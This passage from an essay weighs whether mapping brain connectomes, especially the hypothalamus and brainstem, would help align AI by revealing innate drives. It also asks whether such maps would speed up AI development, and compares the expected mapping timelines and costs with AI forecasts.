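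*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes that researchers infer the brain's reward functions and build some of them into AI, leaving out any that produce aggression or power-seeking. This assumes that the drives can be separated. If the same circuits contribute to both friendship and spite, removing spite might damage friendship.

### Whether the maps would speed up AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* criticises a related field, which aims to build a program that behaves as a human would, even over long periods. The post accepts that a finished emulation would be valuable, because it would be highly capable and have human values, but argues that the research does harm until it almost completely succeeds. Any project that gets close would first produce emulations of parts of the brain, which AI developers could take, enlarge and train. Filling gaps in the data with machine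 learning would add to the danger, because it can make a partial emulation more capable without making it more human.

The post partly exempts connectomics because a wiring map alone would not produce an emulation. Its author is unsure whether such a map could still help AI developers.

The commenter, evidently Byrnes, admits that even a well-chosen mapping project might speed up AI, but considers the risk small enough to accept. One reason is Byrnes's earlier point that another map would reveal little about how the cortex learns. The other is that building a powerful AI requires a way to pursue a reward, but hardly requires knowing which reward would make it safe. AI developers therefore have little reason to study innate drives and would gain little if someone else did.

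The post's author replies that research meant to make AI safe has sped up AI development before, and that funders could not tell in advance which projects would do so. The author also doubts that studying rewards separately from intelligence would be enough, because a very capable AI might change itself, and whether its values survived would probably depend on how its intelligence works.

The commenter's defence works best for a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem alone. Marblestone's programme includes whole brains, and he hopes the maps will help identify the cortex's learning algorithm. E11 Bio (2024) lists "making more human-like AI" among the reasons to map large brains. A cortical map that reveals as much as Marblestone hopes would be more useful to AI developers, and so more dangerous by Byrnes's standards. If Byrnes is right, the map would do little harm but would also reveal little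 about the cortex's priors.

Investors are already interested in the cortex's algorithm. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Flourish is developing brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models, and that one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's core algorithm. The reported $500 million would cover the low end of the cost range for Marblestone's whole programme.

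### Mapping schedules and AI forecasts

Marblestone conceded to Patel that the research would not be very practical or relevant in "an AI 2027 scenario", a reference to a well-known forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. He thought a transformative event was probably more than five years away and estimated around ten, partly because today's systems look so unlike brains. He made no strong claim that language models could not get there.

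In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything, arrives at the end of 2027. Even E11 Bio's ambitious schedule would not produce a mouse connectome until late 2029, and NIH expects it to take longer.

Expected dates for a human map have moved later. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for whole human connectomes in the 2030s. The 2026 comment suggests a bare-bones human connectome around 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. It also gives better-than-even odds of AGI by 2046. On those figures, a human map could easily come too late.

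The comment answers that mapping is slow and has to happen in sequence, so starting now helps if AGI takes longer than expected. This fits Byrnes's belief that language models will stall and that further progress will need algorithms more like the brain's. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises Byrnes's case that current language models are not AGI, partly because they lag in planning and carrying out long tasks without help. That gap has been narrowing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, had been doubling about every seven months. Byrnes could still be right that something is missing, but the case that there is time to finish the maps now depends heavily on his being right.

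### How much AI could speed up the mapping

AI is already reducing the labour of making a connectome. Google Research trained its tracing software on artificial neuron shapes produced by a model called MoGen, which cut reconstruction errors by 4.4%. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the estimate implies a total of

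157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years.

At $100,000 a year per person, that labour would cost about $360 million, compared with the $7 billion to $21 billion in the Wellcome budget. The estimate presumably assumes the use of Google's latest software. Further improvements to the software, or AI agents that proofread as well as people, could remove most of the remaining labour.

The physical work would still take time. The Wellcome plan allows five years for imaging a mouse brain, so a project that started in 2027 would not have a map until 2032, even if software traced and corrected every neuron instantly. More microscopes would shorten the wait, but someone would have to pay for and build them, and technicians would still have to section a whole brain without losing tissue. Researchers would then need experiments on living animals to find out what the circuits do.

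AI could also supply much of what Jonas and Kording lacked by proposing thousands of algorithms and checking each against the wiring. But an AI that could work out the brain's learning algorithm this way would already be an excellent researcher, and engineers would have built it without the priors that the map was meant to provide. The priors might still make AI cheaper to run, as hoped by Flourish, which says a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times more energy than the human brain to process information.

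Knowledge of innate drives could still be useful at that stage if people had time to apply it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly concludes that emulation would be valuable mainly under a global moratorium on AI, which it considers unlikely, and that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. Mapping the steering subsystem is a smaller project that doesn't require a working emulation, but the maps would also be more useful if governments or companies slowed AI down.

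Researchers may soon be able to test part of Byrnes's claim without waiting for a map of a mammal's brain. The forthcoming larval zebrafish map includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. If researchers can use it to identify unknown drives and confirm them by stimulating the cells, that would support mapping those regions first in mice and people. If they can't, a larger map of the same kind would be harder to justify.
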